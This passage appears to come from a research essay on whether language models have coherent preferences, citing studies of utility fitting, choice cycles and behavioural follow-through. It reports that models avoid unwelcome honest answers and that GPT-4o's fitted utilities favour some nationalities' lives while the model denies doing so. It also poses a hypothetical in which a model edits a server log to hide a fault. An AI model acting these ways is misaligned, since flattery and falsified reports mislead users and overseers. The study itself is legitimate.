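
### How much depends on the question

When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it chose whichever option was labelled A, even when the order was swapped. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering A is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50 per cent preference for each option, and this made the utilities fit better across many models.

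That is a sensible reading of the car example, but averaging would also treat a careless habit of choosing by position as indifference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead counts cycles caused by a bias towards one position as incoherent. The individuation dilemma arises here too, since whether these cycles are incoherent depends on whether "the car, listed first" and "the car, listed second" are the same outcome.

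Other changes to the questions had less effect. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that finding a utility function for a single question is trivial. A model that answers with one token, a word or piece of a word, first gives each possible answer a score. The odds of A over B are e raised to the power of A's score minus B's, so if A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73 per cent chance against B. Economists use the same formula to model human choice, with utilities in place of scores. For one utility function to hold across questions, an option must keep its score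 when the other options change. The models tested were coherent about economic content, but adding an option that was plainly worse than another often changed the odds between the original two, which means at least one of their scores had changed.

Forcing a choice also hides any gaps in a model's preferences. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing one. The models gave one of these answers in 48 to 100 per cent of comparisons, so the completeness seen in forced choices may come from the answer format. "Depends" is a reasonable answer to a partial description, because the missing details could change which option is better.

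### Making an option better

A more demanding test is to improve one option gradually. As the option gets stronger, the model should choose it at least as often over the same alternative. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They asked each model to choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, or about 420,000 questions per model.

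Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-step curves never fell. The models could usually identify the stronger version, picking it 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two versions directly. In the GPT-5.4 family, allowing the model to reason before answering helped more than making it larger.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a clear trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
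|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

These figures contradict the earlier result on cycles less directly than they seem to. If the share of wins drops from 90 to 80 per cent, the curve fails the test, but the model still prefers both versions to the other statement. A cycle occurs only if the share falls from above 50 per cent to below it.

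The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A flat curve is coherent if even the weakest version is clearly better than the other statement, but a model that always answered A would also produce one. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1 per cent, yet its average curve was nearly flat. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning made clear trends rarer, so part of the benefit of reasoning may come from flatter curves. Reasoning did not help every model, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

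### Whether the choices carry over into behaviour

Several researchers have compared what models say they prefer with what they choose in a concrete situation. In *Alignment Revisited*, for example, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told it that it controlled a runaway trolley and asked it to choose. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley was hypothetical too, so both answers were only stated preferences.

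In one set of experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. When offered two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, the models picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear.

More capable models were more consistent in choosing which of two questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and rate of cycles. Without the six models that most favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The evidence that newer models are more consistent is fairly good for some kinds of choice and weak for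 others. Most of these studies include no models newer than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which their developers have since replaced.

In Wang and colleagues' design, each choice has a real consequence, which is that the model has to do the work it chose. A model that picks 40 temperature conversions over 80 may be ranking its own actions, as the "twitch bot" does, so its choice is little evidence of how it ranks states of the world.

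Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the way a model ranks outcomes affects its work. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high, such as saving people of a favoured nationality, and others low.

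| What changed in the prompt | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to and worse when winning would fund something harmful, but their own rankings made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. One explanation is that they did not believe the sponsor was real. Another is that a model can prefer one outcome to another without working harder for it, much as a runner in a charity race might prefer one charity but run equally fast for either. The result shows that a utility function can predict a model's choices between descriptions without predicting its effort.

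Medical decisions give a more practical test. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models patient data and asked them to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate conversations, they asked the models how probable the illness was, because a choice alone could reflect either a belief or a preference. Ignoring deferral, if missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model should diagnose illness whenever its probability is above 20 per cent. A model that diagnoses illness when the probability is 30 per cent might treat a missed illness as worse than a false alarm, or it might estimate the probability to be much higher.

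Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with their probabilities. All the models were poor at describing the trade-off that best explained their own choices. Each decision problem, like the cook's omelet, is a small world with two states and three acts, so the fitted trade-offs apply only to mistakes in that kind of diagnosis.

### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors must be exploitable

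The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who is also one of Wang's co-authors, argues that no amount of scaling will make a language model fully coherent. The argument in Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* runs as follows:

1. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. It then outputs the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities.
2. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities would respect meaning, so its answers to related questions would all reflect one set of underlying probabilities.
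3. Text about preferences is varied, so a good predictor will spread its probability over several rankings.
4. The most probable answers to separate questions can then form a cycle.

Suppose a model spreads its probability over four rankings of A, B and C:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
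| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Most probable answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

If someone asks the three questions in separate conversations, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If it would also pay a little for each swap, it is vulnerable to a money pump. An agent that averaged each option's value across the four rankings would have one number per option, so its choices could not form a cycle.

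Goldstein builds a similar case for beliefs. A model might assign probabilities of 30 per cent to A, 40 per cent to B and 30 per cent to "A or B", even though A and B cannot both be true. It would buy a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens.

The example shows that a cycle can occur, but it isn't enough to support the word "never". If one ranking has a probability above one half, the most probable answer to every question agrees with that ranking, so there is no cycle. Goldstein accepts that a cycle requires the model to be uncertain enough, and argues that training keeps it uncertain because confident predictions fit varied text badly.

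When answers are drawn at random, cycles can occur even if the model is much less uncertain, though they may be rare. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and gives the matching answer to each question with probability q. Three independently drawn answers then form a cycle with probability q(1 − q), which is 24 per cent if q is 0.6, 9 per cent if q is 0.9 and 1 per cent if q is 0.99.

Reinforcement learning weakens the premise about uncertainty. It rewards good answers, not accurate predictions of varied text, so it can push the probability of one answer close to 1. Goldstein considers such training irrelevant because the model still produces probabilities for words. It does, but so would a system that calculated expected values and then put almost all its probability on the letter of the best option, and that system's choices would almost never form a cycle. Reinforcement learning doesn't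 guarantee consistency, though, because there is no particular reason why rewarding a model for working code would make its preferences about kayaks consistent.

Reasoning before answering helps in a different way. Goldstein concedes that a model can be coherent within one conversation, because it can see its earlier answers and fit later ones to them. Similarly, once a model has written in its reasoning that A is worth 7 and B is worth 5, it will almost certainly answer "A". But it might write different numbers in another conversation, so some of the uncertainty moves from the answer to the reasoning. Without memory shared between conversations, the model cannot combine its choices across them, somewhat like a person who brackets narrowly.

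The experiments fit this mixed picture. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models comply best with axioms of rational choice, and Ajayi and colleagues found large gains from reasoning in the GPT-5.4 family but many remaining failures. Goldstein's argument explains how cyclic preferences could arise, but only experiments can show how common they are. Their frequency matters for Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI. The method would work poorly on a system that rarely chooses in cycles or that keeps a record of its trades.

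### What the answers could be about

Every option in these experiments is a partial description. "You receive a kayak" doesn't specify where the kayak is, who paid for it or what a language model would do with it. Mazeika and colleagues asked about the "implied state of the world", but the model has to supply everything the sentence omits, and it could supply different details each time. Consistent answers about 500 such sentences are therefore not evidence that the model ranks complete worlds.

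These experiments are not evidence for or against the view that language models rank complete worlds. An agent that ranks complete worlds and one that ranks only propositions both value "a Democrat wins" by averaging over more specific possibilities, so they can give the same answers.

A good fit also doesn't show whether a model values the facts that a sentence describes. Suppose it prefers saving a child from a terminal illness to saving a company's model weights from deletion. It might value the child's recovery, it might value some feature of its own internal representation that usually accompanies good news, or it might have learned that a helpful assistant gives this answer. All three would produce the same answer, and the choice is hypothetical, so it doesn't affect any child.

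A model's internal activity contains information about which option it will choose, but this doesn't settle what its preferences are about. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. In larger models, these predicted the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to them. The activity would predict the choices whether it represented how good an outcome is or what an assistant would say about it.

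There is some evidence that the preferences a model expresses depend on the role it is playing. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities inferred from its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. It is implausible that the model itself had both sets of preferences. Its ordinary answers may likewise reflect the role of assistant, although that role could still matter a great deal if the model keeps to it whenever it acts.

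The answers also don't all come from one consistent role. Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic utility curves to GPT-4o's choices between numbers of lives saved in different countries, and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly. Either answer could be the better guide to what it would do with real lives at stake, and we can't tell which from the forced choices.

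To separate these possibilities, an experiment would have to let the description differ from the facts, as it does when there is a photograph in front of the keeper's camera. For example, a model that manages a server could either repair a fault or edit the log that reports it. If the model chose the repair even when it expected nobody to find out about the edit, that would be some evidence that it valued a working server over a good report. Even then, it might be repairing the fault only because that is what a good assistant does.
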